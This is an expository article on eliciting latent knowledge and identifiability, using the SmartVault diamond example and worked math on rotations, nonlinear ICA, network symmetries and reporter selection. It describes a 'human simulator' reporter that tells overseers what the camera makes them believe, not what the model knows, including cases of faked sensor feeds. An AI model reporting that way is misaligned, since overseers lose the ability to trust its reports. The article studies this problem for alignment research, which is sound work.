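# Non-identifiable representations and the problem of reading an AI system's knowledge in human concepts

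## What does it mean to match an AI's internal concepts to human ones?

Machine-learning models compute their outputs using internal variables, which are long lists of numbers with no meaning assigned in advance. A model that predicts well must carry information about whatever drives its predictions, but training does not require it to represent that information in human concepts. A latent variable is a quantity, inside a model or in the world, that is inferred rather than observed directly. An ontology is the set of variables and concepts that a person or model uses to describe the world. Ontology identification is the task of finding which parts or functions of a model's internal state correspond to given human concepts. It matters most when people want to learn something from a model that they cannot check. The task is hard because quite different internal variables can support exactly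 the same predictions.

### The diamond and the camera

The standard example is the SmartVault, from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the Alignment Research Center. The SmartVault is an imagined building full of sensors and actuators that protects a diamond. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot work the actuators, so an AI system operates them. The core of the system is a predictor, a trained model that takes the footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches through many action sequences, scores the predicted footage by how good it would look to a person, and carries out the sequence that scores best.

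People can follow some of these sequences, but others are far too complicated. One of those may end with a replica on the pedestal, or with a thief who feeds the camera a false picture and takes the real diamond. In both cases the footage still shows what looks like a safe diamond. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor must somewhere have computed that the tampering would happen, even though the footage doesn't show it.

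Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows, including facts that its overseers cannot check. Christiano and colleagues use informal signs of knowledge rather than a formal definition. The most useful sign is that some feature of the model's computation robustly tracks the fact and thereby improves the model's predictions.

The obvious remedy is to add a second output to the predictor, called a reporter, that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in human terms. Engineers can train the reporter on cases where people are sure of the answer, such as a vault run by a weak AI whose attempts at tampering anyone would notice. They hope it will still answer correctly in harder cases, where people are unsure.

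Two very different reporters would pass this training. Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human both reason with Bayes nets, which are graphs of variables in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that point to it. A direct translator maps the predictor's variables onto the human's variables and uses the result to answer, so it reports what the predictor represents as true. A human simulator takes only the actions and the footage from the predictor and reports what a person would infer from them.

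Let $z$ be the predictor's internal state and $v(z)$ the part of it that a person can see. The direct translator computes some function $T(z)$. The human simulator computes $H(v(z))$, where $H$ is human inference, so anything in $z$ that does not affect $v(z)$ cannot affect the simulator's answer. The two respond as follows when asked whether the diamond is still there.

| What happens | Predicted footage | Direct translator | Human simulator |
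|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody steals anything | Diamond on pedestal | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief fakes the feed, then takes the diamond | Diamond on pedestal | No | Yes |

Only the first two cases can enter the training set with trustworthy labels, and in both $T(z) = H(v(z))$, so the two reporters have identical training error. If the labellers make mistakes, the human simulator reproduces them and so scores better than the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues mostly set such errors aside, since the problem remains without them. They also consider penalties that might lead training to produce the direct translator, but judge none of them sufficient in the worst case.

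A direct translator is honest, which does not make it infallible. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, put the distinction formally. An answer $y$ to a question about a variable $Y$ is truthful if $Y = y$. It is honest if no other value is more probable in the agent's own model, given what the agent observes:

$$\Pr\nolimits_A(Y = y \mid o) \;\ge\; \Pr\nolimits_A(Y = y' \mid o) \quad \text{for every } y'.$$

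If a thief deceived the predictor as well as the owner, the direct translator would honestly give the false answer "yes". Friedl and colleagues also broaden the human simulator into an "evaluation simulator", because the judge of the answers need not be a person. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), which describes a method of training language models under oversight of varying quality, still uses both original terms, "direct translator" and "human simulator".

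### Where the two ontologies differ

Christiano and colleagues use "ontology identification" for a special case of ELK in which the learned model does inference in an unfamiliar probabilistic model that corresponds in some way to the human's, and the hard part is finding the correspondence. The Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, *ARC's first technical report*, also describes the core difficulty as learning to map between the two models. Full ELK is broader, because a predictor might also run its own learning or planning processes, each with its own latent knowledge. In 2021 Christiano and colleagues could not say whether ontology identification made up 5% or 50% of the remaining difficulty. They credit the problem to earlier work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on how to carry human goals over into an AI's model of the world.

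Sometimes the map is easy to write down. Suppose the human has one variable for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack", while the predictor has a variable for every point in space whose value is whatever occupies that point. The direct translator searches the points for the diamond and looks up which human value covers that position. Even in this simple case, "where the diamond is" corresponds to a function of very many internal variables rather than to a single one, which is why the definition of ontology identification includes functions as well as parts.

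The vault's predictor works here at a lower level than its owner, and physics supplies more extreme cases, such as a model that represents only atoms, or vibrating strings, where people see solid objects. Christiano and colleagues work one such case out in full with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. The imagined humans in this world see only counts of live cells over large blocks of the grid. From these they have learned to talk about objects, among them a thing of size five that moves diagonally. The predictor has no objects, only a probability $P(\tau)$ for each possible history $\tau$ of the whole grid. Asked for the probability that such an object is at location $\ell$ at time $t$, the direct translator adds up the histories that contain the right pattern of cells:

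$$\sum_{\tau} P(\tau)\,\mathbf{1}[\text{pattern at } \ell \text{ at time } t \text{ in } \tau].$$

The human simulator converts each history into the counts $c(\tau)$ that people would see, and averages what they would conclude:

$$\sum_{\tau} P(\tau)\,P_{\text{human}}(\text{object at } \ell \text{ at time } t \mid c(\tau)).$$

The example is a fair test of a training method because the second formula is the wrong translation on any view of what concepts are, and a method that produces it has failed.

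A model's concepts can also be higher-level than the human ones we want to match. A model might forecast the long run from principles about memes and sociology, without any variable for what an individual person believes or wants. It could still predict very well what individuals would say, which is what a human simulator needs.

Christiano and colleagues worry less about either of these than about "messy" mismatches, which nobody could cleanly describe as a higher or lower level, or perhaps as abstractions of any kind. They think the deep physical mismatch is unlikely to occur at all. In a messy mismatch, a model's rules of thumb about how to think might be inseparable from its beliefs about objects, or the model might work from a mass of correlations with no hierarchy. Their evidence was slight, as they acknowledged. People who looked inside the large language models of 2021 recognised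 some of the structures but failed to recognise many others. Christiano and colleagues thought it also possible that these models mostly use human concepts that nobody had yet located.

To keep the problem manageable, "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" restricts it to questions whose answer would be unambiguous to someone who understood what had happened, and calls this restricted problem narrow elicitation. For example, a thief who quickly swaps the diamond for a fake has clearly stolen it. If someone replaces its carbon atoms one at a time over many years, whether the original diamond is still there depends on what we mean by "diamond", so narrow elicitation excludes the question.

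Even with this restriction, a good translation is hard to achieve. Suppose a model describes the world as constantly changing fields, and someone asks it whether this is the chair they were sitting on a minute ago. The answer should be yes, even though nothing in the model's ontology persists. If somebody has secretly substituted an identical chair, it would be plainly wrong to answer that the chair looks the same because nothing happened to it. The human concept depends on why the chair looks the same, and a good translation has to preserve that. The same reasoning applies, though less clearly, to concepts that belong to a mistaken theory. For people who blame influenza on miasma, "there was miasma at the party" is a reasonable report if ten guests caught the virus from one another, but a bad one if someone poisoned them.

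Narrow elicitation avoids the hardest philosophical problems, but not all of them. Christiano and colleagues concede that they cannot say precisely what the translating functions should do, or even why such functions should exist. Their intuition is that the predictor's variables and the human's variables both correspond to reality, and that translation combines the two correspondences. This assumes that the predictor's good predictions establish a single, definite correspondence between its variables and reality.

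### Identifiability

Statisticians have a name for the property that intuition needs. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, define it for a probabilistic model, meaning a family of distributions $P_\theta$ over possible observations, one for each setting $\theta$ of the parameters. The model is identifiable if two settings that give the same distribution must be the same setting:

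$$P_{\theta_1} = P_{\theta_2} \;\Rightarrow\; \theta_1 = \theta_2.$$

Identifiability is a property of the model and does not depend on the estimation method. If a model is not identifiable, more data of the same kind will not help.

Their example of failure is a simulated coin. A computer draws a hidden number from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and prints "heads" if the number is positive. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio $\mu/\sigma$. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 and a mean of 3 with a standard deviation of 6 both give about 69% heads, so we can't tell them apart from the tosses, however many we see.

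The tosses do settle something, though, namely the ratio, and with it whether $\mu$ is positive. To capture such partial success, theorists weaken the definition. In the version that *Identifying through Flows for Recovering Latent Representations* (2019) adopts, a model is identifiable up to an equivalence relation $\sim$ if

$$P_{\theta} = P_{\theta'} \;\Rightarrow\; \theta \sim \theta'.$$

For the coin, two settings are equivalent when one is a positive multiple of the other. We can answer a question from the data exactly when the answer is the same for all equivalent settings. We can therefore tell whether $\mu$ is positive, but not whether $\sigma$ is above 4.

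For latent variables, the relation usually specifies which transformations could turn one acceptable set of variables into another. Suppose the vault's predictor needs only two quantities, the diamond's distance $d$ from its pedestal and the discrepancy $c$ between the camera feed and the room. The usual classes of transformations, from least ambiguity to most, would allow codes like these.

| Identifiable up to | A pair of numbers the predictor might store |
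|---|---|
| Order and sign | $(-c,\; d)$ |
| Rotation | $\left(\tfrac{d-c}{\sqrt2},\; \tfrac{d+c}{\sqrt2}\right)$ |
| Any invertible linear map | $(2d+c,\; d+c)$ |
| Any invertible map | $(u,\; c+u^3)$, where $u = d + c^3$ |

Ambiguity in the order and sign of the learned variables is nearly harmless. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* that the data can't settle it, since an object's horizontal position can run from left to right or from right to left. The variables' units are often unknown too. In an example from *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026), the three learned variables are 2 times the third true variable, −1 times the first, and 0.5 times the second, so each still represents a single true variable.

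Under rotation, neither stored number is the camera discrepancy, although a weighted sum of the two recovers it. Classical factor analysis, which explains many measurements by a few hidden normally distributed factors, has the same ambiguity. The linear class is wider still because the axes need not stay at right angles. Within this class, analysts commonly choose a representation by convention. *Identifiability of latent variable models with flexible latent distributions* (2026), for example, describes a family of equivalent representations in which every latent variable has unit variance but the variables can correlate. Practitioners then pick a member that is simple to interpret. This is a sensible way to choose, but a representation's ease of interpretation is not evidence that the model or the world is organised that way.

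With an arbitrary invertible map, even a weighted sum fails. Getting $c$ from the last code in the table requires subtracting the cube of the first number from the second, and nothing in the predictions indicates this step. Nonlinear models can come close to this extreme. Hyvärinen and colleagues review a proof that, for independently drawn data, assuming the latent variables are independent is far from enough to determine them. In intermediate cases, each variable may be known up to its own invertible distortion, without any mixing, or a group of variables may be recoverable as a group while its members remain scrambled among themselves, as in the block-identifiability of *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2024).

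A neural network allows the same freedom between its stages. If one stage computes $z$ and the next computes $g(z)$, an engineer can replace $z$ with $h(z)$, for any invertible $h$, and have the next stage apply $h^{-1}$ before $g$. The output is still $g(z)$. This kind of change is called a re-encoding.

The vault example therefore raises two separate problems. We may not know which of many equivalent internal codes a model uses (encoding ambiguity), and we may not know which of several reporters that fit all the labels gives the intended answer on unlabeled cases (reporter ambiguity).

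Solving ontology mismatch would not rule out the evaluation simulator. Friedl and colleagues assume away the mismatch by giving the developers and the agent one set of variables with agreed names, and training can still produce an evaluation simulator. Ontology mismatch also may not need a complete solution, since the owner of the diamond wants a correct answer about the diamond and may have no use for a uniquely correct list of the predictor's variables. Does a solution have to recover the variables that really generated the data, or only some set that comes out the same every time? And how much of the remaining ambiguity can training, shared abstractions, linear structure or a handful of human labels remove before someone inspecting the model has to choose between explanations that fit equally well?

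## How much do correct predictions leave open about a model's internal variables?

Rotation is the easiest case to check by hand. Suppose we measure the diamond's distance $d$ and the camera discrepancy $c$ on scales where each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and suppose the two are independent and follow normal distributions. One predictor stores $(d, c)$. Another stores the rotated code introduced earlier,

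$$t_1 = \frac{d-c}{\sqrt2}, \qquad t_2 = \frac{d+c}{\sqrt2},$$

which turns the coordinates by 45 degrees. When $d = 2$ and $c = 1$, this other predictor stores 0.71 and 2.12. A change in either $d$ or $c$ alters both numbers.

Statistically, though, the pair $(t_1, t_2)$ is indistinguishable from $(d, c)$. The joint density of two independent standard normal variables depends only on the sum of their squares:

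$$p(d,c) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\, e^{-(d^2+c^2)/2}.$$

In the example, the squares add to $4 + 1 = 5$ before the rotation and $0.5 + 4.5 = 5$ after it, so both pairs have a density of about 0.013. A rotation preserves this sum at every point and does not stretch or shrink areas, so $t_1$ and $t_2$ are also independent standard normal variables. If one predictor computes footage as $F(d,c)$, the other can compute it as $F\!\left(\tfrac{t_1+t_2}{\sqrt2}, \tfrac{t_2-t_1}{\sqrt2}\right)$, and every possible video will have the same probability under both.

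Any other angle of rotation would fit the measurements equally well. Hyvärinen and colleagues add a counting argument for the linear case. With $n$ hidden normal variables and $n$ measurements, the mixing matrix has $n^2$ unknown entries, but the covariances give only about $n^2/2$ equations. With ten variables, there are 100 unknowns and 55 equations.

Other distributions can reveal the rotation. If $d$ and $c$ are each spread evenly between −1 and 1, their possible values fill a square, and the rotation turns that square onto one corner. Then $t_1$ and $t_2$ depend on each other: when $t_1$ takes its largest value, 1.41, $t_2$ has to be 0. An analyst who knows that the original variables were independent can therefore detect the rotation and undo it. Linear independent component analysis (ICA) does this by searching for the weighted sums whose distributions are furthest from normal, since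 a sum of independent variables is generally closer to normal than the variables themselves. This recovers the original variables, up to order, sign and scale.

### Independence is not enough in nonlinear models

Linear ICA does not work on camera footage, because it requires the observations to be weighted sums of the hidden variables. *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen and Pajunen, 1998) shows that if the mixing function can be anything, there are always infinitely many solutions, which differ by much more than order and scale. The usual reference for this result is their 1999 journal article.

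The core of the argument is a construction that Darmois published in 1952. For any two continuous observed variables $x_1$ and $x_2$, define

$$g(\xi_1, \xi_2) = P(x_2 < \xi_2 \mid x_1 = \xi_1).$$

Independence alone cannot identify the two hidden variables behind data on height and weight. For each person, $g$ is the share of people of the same height who weigh less. Within every height group, $g$ runs evenly from 0 to 1, so knowing a person's $g$ doesn't help us predict their height. Height and $g$ are therefore independent, and together they determine weight, so they pass the test for being the hidden variables. We could equally have started from weight and computed each person's rank in height among people of that weight, or started from weight divided by the square of height. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) points out that independence alone would let us count any observed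 variable as an independent component, which is absurd. Knowing the distributions of the true variables does not help either, because we can transform each false variable until its distribution matches.

In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved a version of this for machine learning. Roughly, a representation is disentangled if changing one true factor changes only one learned variable. Many researchers had hoped to learn such representations from unlabelled data.

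The theorem assumes a vector $z$ of at least two latent variables whose joint density is the product of their separate densities, $p(z) = \prod_i p(z_i)$. The variables are thus continuous and independent. It concludes that there are infinitely many invertible functions $f$, each mapping the range of $z$ onto itself, such that $f(z)$ has exactly the same distribution as $z$ and yet

$$\frac{\partial f_i(u)}{\partial u_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{for all } i \text{ and } j$$

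at almost every point $u$. In other words, every new variable responds to every old one.

The proof builds $f$ explicitly. Suppose now that $d$ is spread evenly between 0 and 10 metres, $c$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the two are independent. A plain rotation would be detectable here, as it was with the square, so Locatello and colleagues convert the variables to normal ones before rotating. They first replace each value with its cumulative probability, the share of cases with a lower value. These shares are always spread evenly between 0 and 1. They then convert each share to the matching point on a standard normal curve, so that 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes 1.28. After rotating the pair, they reverse both conversions. The table shows these steps for one case, then for the same case with only $c$ changed.

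| Step | $d = 9,\; c = 0.5$ | $d = 9,\; c = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|
| Convert to uniform | (0.90, 0.50) | (0.90, 0.60) |
| Convert to normal | (1.28, 0.00) | (1.28, 0.25) |
| Rotate by 45 degrees | (0.91, 0.91) | (0.73, 1.09) |
| Convert back to uniform | (0.82, 0.82) | (0.77, 0.86) |
| Convert back to the original scales | (8.2, 0.82) | (7.7, 0.86) |

A change in the camera discrepancy alone has moved the new "distance" from 8.2 to 7.7 and the new "discrepancy" from 0.82 to 0.86. Over many cases, however, the new variables cover the same ranges as the old ones, just as evenly and just as independently. With $g$ for the conversion to uniform variables, $h$ for the conversion to normal ones and $A$ for the rotation, the whole function is

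$$f(u) = g^{-1}\big(h^{-1}(A\,h(g(u)))\big).$$

Any orthogonal matrix without zero entries can serve as $A$, and there are infinitely many of these in every dimension above one.

Two different processes can produce the same distribution of observations. The first samples $z$ and generates an observation from it. The second samples $\hat z = f(z)$, applies $f^{-1}$ to recover $z$, and then generates an observation in the same way. If a learning method perfectly disentangles $z$, its representation is thoroughly entangled with respect to $\hat z$, and nothing in the observations shows which set of variables is the real one. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses that this remains true with infinite data.

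Locatello and colleagues' theorem assumes that the latent variables are independent, though they expect the result to extend to dependent ones. The theorem also does not cover binary variables, because its construction requires variables with a density. Lee and Gu (2025), in *On Theoretical Identifiability of Discrete Latent Causal Graphical Models*, prove that binary latent variables can be identified under certain conditions. Their running example is a school test, where each latent variable is whether a student has mastered some skill, and we see only the answers. They require two separate sets of questions. In each set, one question depends on a single skill, the next depends on a second skill and possibly the first, and so on until every skill has appeared. Under this and some milder conditions, the distribution of answers determines how the skills are distributed and which questions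 depend on which skills. The skills themselves remain ambiguous only in what to call them and which value stands for "mastered". Nobody has shown that the variables in a large neural network are binary or that they connect to its data in this pattern, so the result mainly shows that the right structure can remove the ambiguity. Structure in time, or an extra observed variable alongside the data, can also remove it.

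### Re-encoding inside a network

The room for re-encoding a neural network depends on what lies between one layer and the next. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, survey the changes to weights that leave a network's output the same for every input. Between two linear layers with weight matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$, any invertible matrix $M$ gives a re-encoding:

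$$(W_2 M^{-1})(M W_1)\,x = W_2 W_1 x.$$

Suppose the hidden layer $W_1 x$ holds $(d, c)$ and the next layer reads off $c$ with weights $(0, 1)$. If

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

the hidden layer now holds $(2d+c,\; d+c)$ and the new reading weights are $(-1, 2)$. They give $-(2d+c) + 2(d+c) = c$, exactly as before.

Most networks apply a nonlinear function to each unit separately between layers. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a function removes most of the freedom to mix units. Suppose two units receive the inputs $(-3, 1)$ on one occasion and $(-1, 1)$ on another. ReLU turns both into $(0, 1)$, so later layers cannot respond differently to them. If we instead add twice the second unit's input to the first's before the ReLU, the inputs become $(-1, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$, which ReLU turns into $(0, 1)$ and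 $(1, 1)$. The two cases now differ after the ReLU, and no invertible matrix applied afterwards can make them equal again.

Godfrey and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, studied which matrices do pass through a nonlinearity $\sigma$. These are the invertible matrices $A$ for which some invertible $B$ satisfies

$$\sigma(Az) = B\,\sigma(z) \quad \text{for every } z.$$

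*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) explains that for ReLU, every such $A$ is a permutation matrix times a diagonal matrix with positive entries. We can reorder the units, or multiply a unit's incoming weights by 5 and divide its outgoing weights by 5, but we cannot blend two units. According to *Relative Representations* (2024), the allowed matrices for GELU and sigmoid also only reorder and rescale units. For tanh, an S-shaped function symmetric about zero, Zhao and colleagues report that networks computing the same function must, under known conditions, have the same weights up to the order and signs of their units.

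The nonlinearity in a ReLU network restricts how we can re-encode a given layer while the rest of the architecture stays fixed, but this doesn't imply that each unit stands for one meaningful quantity. A network may have had a unit for $d + c$ from the start, and the nonlinearity then restricts how we can re-encode that mixture just as it would for a unit for $c$.

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, also keep some of the linear freedom. An attention head multiplies each token's activations by a query matrix $W^Q$ and a key matrix $W^K$, and the resulting queries and keys affect the output only through their inner products. Replacing $W^Q$ by $W^Q M^{-1}$ and $W^K$ by $W^K M^{\top}$ leaves these inner products unchanged for any invertible $M$. A head's value and output matrices can be changed in a similar way without affecting the result. The individual coordinates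 of a query, key or value vector therefore have no fixed meaning in the standard form of attention that Zhao and colleagues analyse.

Even in ReLU networks, spare units allow further changes to the parameters that leave the outputs the same. The survey's simplest example is a single unit computing $\mathrm{ReLU}(ax+b)$. When $a = 0$, it outputs zero whether $b$ is 0 or −1, although no rescaling turns one setting into the other. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) worked out how much such redundancy can change a network with one hidden layer. They compared networks by their representational similarity matrix, which lists the inner product of the hidden activations for every pair of test inputs. Neuroscientists use the same matrix to compare brains with models. Reordering the units does not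 change the matrix.

Theiss and colleagues began with small networks that had learned XOR, the function that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They added a unit with an outgoing weight of zero to one network, then duplicated the unit and scaled it up. The network's output did not change, because nothing downstream used the new units, but their activations dominated the similarity matrix. The original and modified networks therefore computed the same function but had almost uncorrelated matrices. The general theorem is that if a network has at least about as many input dimensions as there are test inputs, adding enough spare units can bring its matrix's correlation with any chosen reference matrix as close as we like to 1 or −1. For ten test inputs, 44 units beyond the minimum are enough.

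These extreme cases are artificial, and a preference for small weights would eliminate them under conditions that Theiss and colleagues specify. But they show that someone could read a concept accurately from units that have no influence on the output. Christiano and colleagues proposed that a feature of the computation is a sign of knowledge if it improves the model's predictions. By that standard, those units would not count as something the model knows.

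### Equal loss and different behaviour

Everything up to this point leaves the model's output the same on every input. A low loss guarantees much less, since it measures predictions only on the data, weighted by how often each case occurs. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, examined what follows for language models. The usual training objective amounts to minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the true distribution of text $p$ to the model's distribution $q$:

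$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

A text that never occurs has $p(x) = 0$, so it adds nothing to the sum. Two models can therefore both have a divergence of exactly zero and still continue such a text in completely different ways.

To demonstrate this, Reizinger and colleagues trained small transformers on strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as "aaabbb". These strings obey a count rule (equal numbers of a's and b's) and an order rule (no a follows a b). A prompt such as "abaa" breaks the order rule, so it has probability zero in the training data, but a model could still obey the count rule by continuing with "bb". Reizinger and colleagues measured how often models did so on eight-letter prompts. Besides the ordinary model, they trained two variants with an extra loss on zero-probability prompts, which pushed one variant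 towards unequal counts and the other towards equal counts.

| Additional training on impossible prompts | Validation loss | Completions with equal counts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0215 | 43.7% |
| Towards unequal counts | 0.0223 | 0% |
| Towards equal counts | 0.0199 | 83% |

The losses are nearly the same, so they don't reveal that one model always breaks the counting rule on these prompts while another usually keeps it. The two variants received deliberate extra training, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training would produce such extremes. But even the ordinary model, trained with 20 random seeds, ranged from 34% to 63%.

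This is closer to reporter ambiguity than to encoding ambiguity because the models, like the direct translator and the human simulator, differ only on cases outside the training set.

Almost nothing in real text has a probability of exactly zero, so Reizinger and colleagues also give an example where the divergence is tiny but not zero. It concerns in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. They start from an idealised distribution of text for which earlier work had proved this ability, and change it only on texts that consist of $n$ worked examples followed by a test question. There they shift slightly more than half the gap between the probabilities of the top two answers from the leading answer to the runner-up, so that the model prefers the wrong one. Texts in this format become exponentially rarer as $n$ grows, so the divergence falls below any given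 threshold when $n$ is large enough. The counterexample is artificial, and each value of $n$ needs its own altered distribution, but it shows that a nearly perfect loss cannot by itself guarantee an ability that depends on rare inputs.

A small divergence between two models' predictions doesn't tightly constrain their internal variables either. If two language models assign exactly the same next-token probabilities, then under suitable conditions their last hidden layers are the same up to an invertible linear map. But Nelson and colleagues cite a proof that two models can differ substantially in that layer even when the KL divergence between their next-token distributions is small.

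The encoding can also matter when someone trains a model further, because gradient descent acts on the weights. Reizinger and colleagues describe an experiment by Liu and co-workers, who embedded a small transformer in a larger one without changing the function it computed. Ordinary training of the larger model produced a different solution with the same pre-training loss, but after fine-tuning, the two solutions' accuracies differed by 10%.

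### What the objective permits and what training finds

The theorems describe the set of solutions that score equally well on an objective, but not how likely a training run is to end at any of them. Locatello and colleagues say that learning disentangled representations may still be possible in practice, if the learning method favours certain solutions and the world happens to match them. Such preferences, which come from the architecture, the optimiser and other choices, are called inductive biases. The ordinary model in the letter experiment must have had some, since it kept the counting rule in 43.7% of cases, while an untrained model never did and the loss did not reward keeping it. Reizinger and colleagues compare inductive biases to a prior distribution over models.

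The biases available in 2018 did not reliably produce disentangled variables. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 image models on seven datasets, using six methods designed to encourage disentanglement and 50 random seeds for each setting. The random seed and the tuning settings seemed to matter more than the method. Some runs produced well-disentangled variables, but the team found no way to identify them without labels for the true factors. These were small models of simple images, so the finding does not carry over directly to large language models.

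Because the function $f$ is invertible, the distance and the discrepancy can be recovered exactly from the scrambled pair, so the theorems do not imply that any information is lost. Every equivalent code also has a direct translator. From the stored values $(8.2, 0.82)$ in the earlier table, the right translator would compute a discrepancy of 0.5, while a translator made for the original code would give 0.82.

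## Does translation need the true variables, or only the same ones every time?

For a single trained model, translation needs neither. Suppose a reporter $T$ gives the right answers from the internal state $z$, and an engineer then re-encodes the model so that it stores $z' = h(z)$. The reporter

$$T'(z') = T(h^{-1}(z'))$$

undoes the re-encoding and applies $T$ to the result. Because $h^{-1}(h(z)) = z$, it gives the same answer as before in every case, including cases that nobody can label. In the earlier example of two linear layers, a linear reporter for $c$ can simply use the next layer's new weights.

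The human simulator also carries over, since $H(v(h^{-1}(z')))$ gives the same answers as before. Every reporter that fits the labels in one encoding has a counterpart in the other that gives the same answer on every input. The choice of reporter is therefore equally ambiguous in both encodings, and settling on one would not reduce the ambiguity.

The rule from the coin example, that we can answer a question when all equivalent settings agree on it, covers such cases too. *Indeterminacy in Generative Models* (2022) applies the rule to tasks that use latent variables, and calls a task identifiable if all equivalent settings give the same result. For example, suppose the only ambiguity is a separate invertible distortion of each latent variable. Testing whether one of these variables is independent of some observed quantity is then identifiable, because the distortion doesn't change whether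 they are independent. *Identifying Metric Structures of Deep Latent Variable Models* (2025) looks for tasks that are identifiable even when equivalent codes can differ by any smooth map with a smooth inverse.

All this assumes that the state contains the fact, which good predictions do not guarantee. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) splits a predictor into a representation and a head, the later layers that turn the representation into an output. Behaviour determines a property of the representation exactly when every admissible split of the same predictor shares that property. Many properties fail this test because a representation can carry extra information that the head ignores, like the spare units in Theiss and colleagues' networks. Two predictors could forecast identical footage even if only one stores whether the diamond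 is still there. No reporter $T$ exists for the other. Re-encoding is a milder change because it is invertible, so it preserves whatever the state contains.

### When the encoding affects the answer

The derivation allows any function to serve as a reporter, but in practice engineers search a limited family of functions, and a training method picks one.

The family of reporters may not contain $T \circ h^{-1}$. If $T$ and $h$ are both linear, then $T \circ h^{-1}$ is linear too, so a search over linear reporters can still find it. But in the code $(u,\; c+u^3)$ from the first section, reading $c$ requires subtracting $u^3$, which a linear reporter cannot do. An engineer who tried only linear reporters on that code could wrongly conclude that the model does not represent the camera discrepancy.

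Even a family that contains all the right functions can cause problems if training favours some of them for reasons that depend on the basis, meaning the choice of axes and units. *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (2022) proves that fitting a predictor by maximum likelihood, with no penalty on its weights, gives the same model on any two linearly equivalent representations. Penalties break this equivalence to different degrees. Rotating the weights $(1, 0)$ by 45 degrees gives about $(0.71, 0.71)$. The sum of squares stays at 1, so a penalty on squared weights is unaffected by rotation, although it does change with scale. The sum of absolute values rises from 1 to about 1.41, so a penalty that favours sparse weights changes with rotation as well. This dependence on rotation can be useful, because the same paper also shows that sparse predictors generalise better from disentangled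 representations.

In the vault, the choice of units alone can decide between an honest answer and a false one. As an illustration, take a model with just two internal variables. $D$ is 1 if the diamond is present and 0 if it is not, and $S$ is 1 if the camera shows a diamond and 0 if it doesn't. In all the labelled cases nobody has tampered with the camera, so $D = S$. Every reporter of the form

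$$aD + (1-a)S$$

then fits the labels perfectly. With $a = 1$ it is the direct translator, and with $a = 0$ it reports only what the camera shows. The training method has to choose $a$, and a common rule is to take the linear reporter whose weights have the smallest sum of squares.

Suppose the model stores $(D, 10S)$, and later layers divide the second number by 10 when they use it. The weight on the first number is $a$ and the weight on the second is $(1-a)/10$, so the rule minimises

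$$a^2 + \frac{(1-a)^2}{100},$$

which gives $a = 1/101$. When a thief fakes the feed and takes the diamond, $D = 0$ and $S = 1$, and the reporter's answer is $1 - a = 100/101$. If the model stores $(10D, S)$ instead, the same calculation gives $a = 100/101$.

| Stored variables | Smallest-norm weights | Answer when $D = 0$, $S = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $(D,\; 10S)$ | $(1/101,\; 10/101)$ | $100/101$, wrong |
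| $(D,\; S)$ | $(1/2,\; 1/2)$ | $1/2$, undecided |
| $(10D,\; S)$ | $(10/101,\; 1/101)$ | $1/101$, right |

The three models make the same predictions and the three reporters fit the same labels. The rule favours whichever variable the model happens to store on a larger scale, because a reporter can read that variable with a small weight.

A natural repair is to put every model's variables into a standard form before training the reporter. Whitening, for example, transforms them linearly so that each has variance 1 and no two are correlated. Suppose we whiten on a large set of unlabelled cases, some of which involve tampering, and let the reporter add a constant. The sum of its squared weights then equals the variance of its answers over those cases, whichever linear code the model started with. The labels fix its answers in the untampered cases, so only its answer in the tampered cases can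 lower the variance, which is smallest when that answer is the average of all the others. If the diamond is present in 90% of untampered cases, then under every linear re-encoding the reporter answers 0.9 when a thief has tampered with the camera and taken the diamond, although the correct answer is 0.

### Consistent and correct representations

People may also want to use a reporter again after retraining the model, and then they need to know how the new code relates to the old one. Nelson and colleagues separate two kinds of stability that earlier work had often treated as one. Let $f_\theta(x)$ be the representation that a model with parameters $\theta$ computes for input $x$, and let $\mathcal H$ be a class of simple transformations, such as rotations. The model is statistically identifiable up to $\mathcal H$, within an error tolerance $\epsilon$, if for any two parameter settings $\theta$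 and $\theta'$ that minimise the expected loss there is some $h$ in $\mathcal H$ with

$$\lVert f_\theta - h \circ f_{\theta'} \rVert \le \epsilon.$$

The norm here is the largest distance between the two sides over all inputs, except those with probability zero. When $\epsilon = 0$, the representations must match exactly after the transformation.

Structural identifiability compares each representation with the variables $u(x)$ that actually generated the input. For every setting that minimises the expected loss, some $h$ in $\mathcal H$ must satisfy

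$$\lVert h \circ f_\theta - u \rVert \le \epsilon.$$

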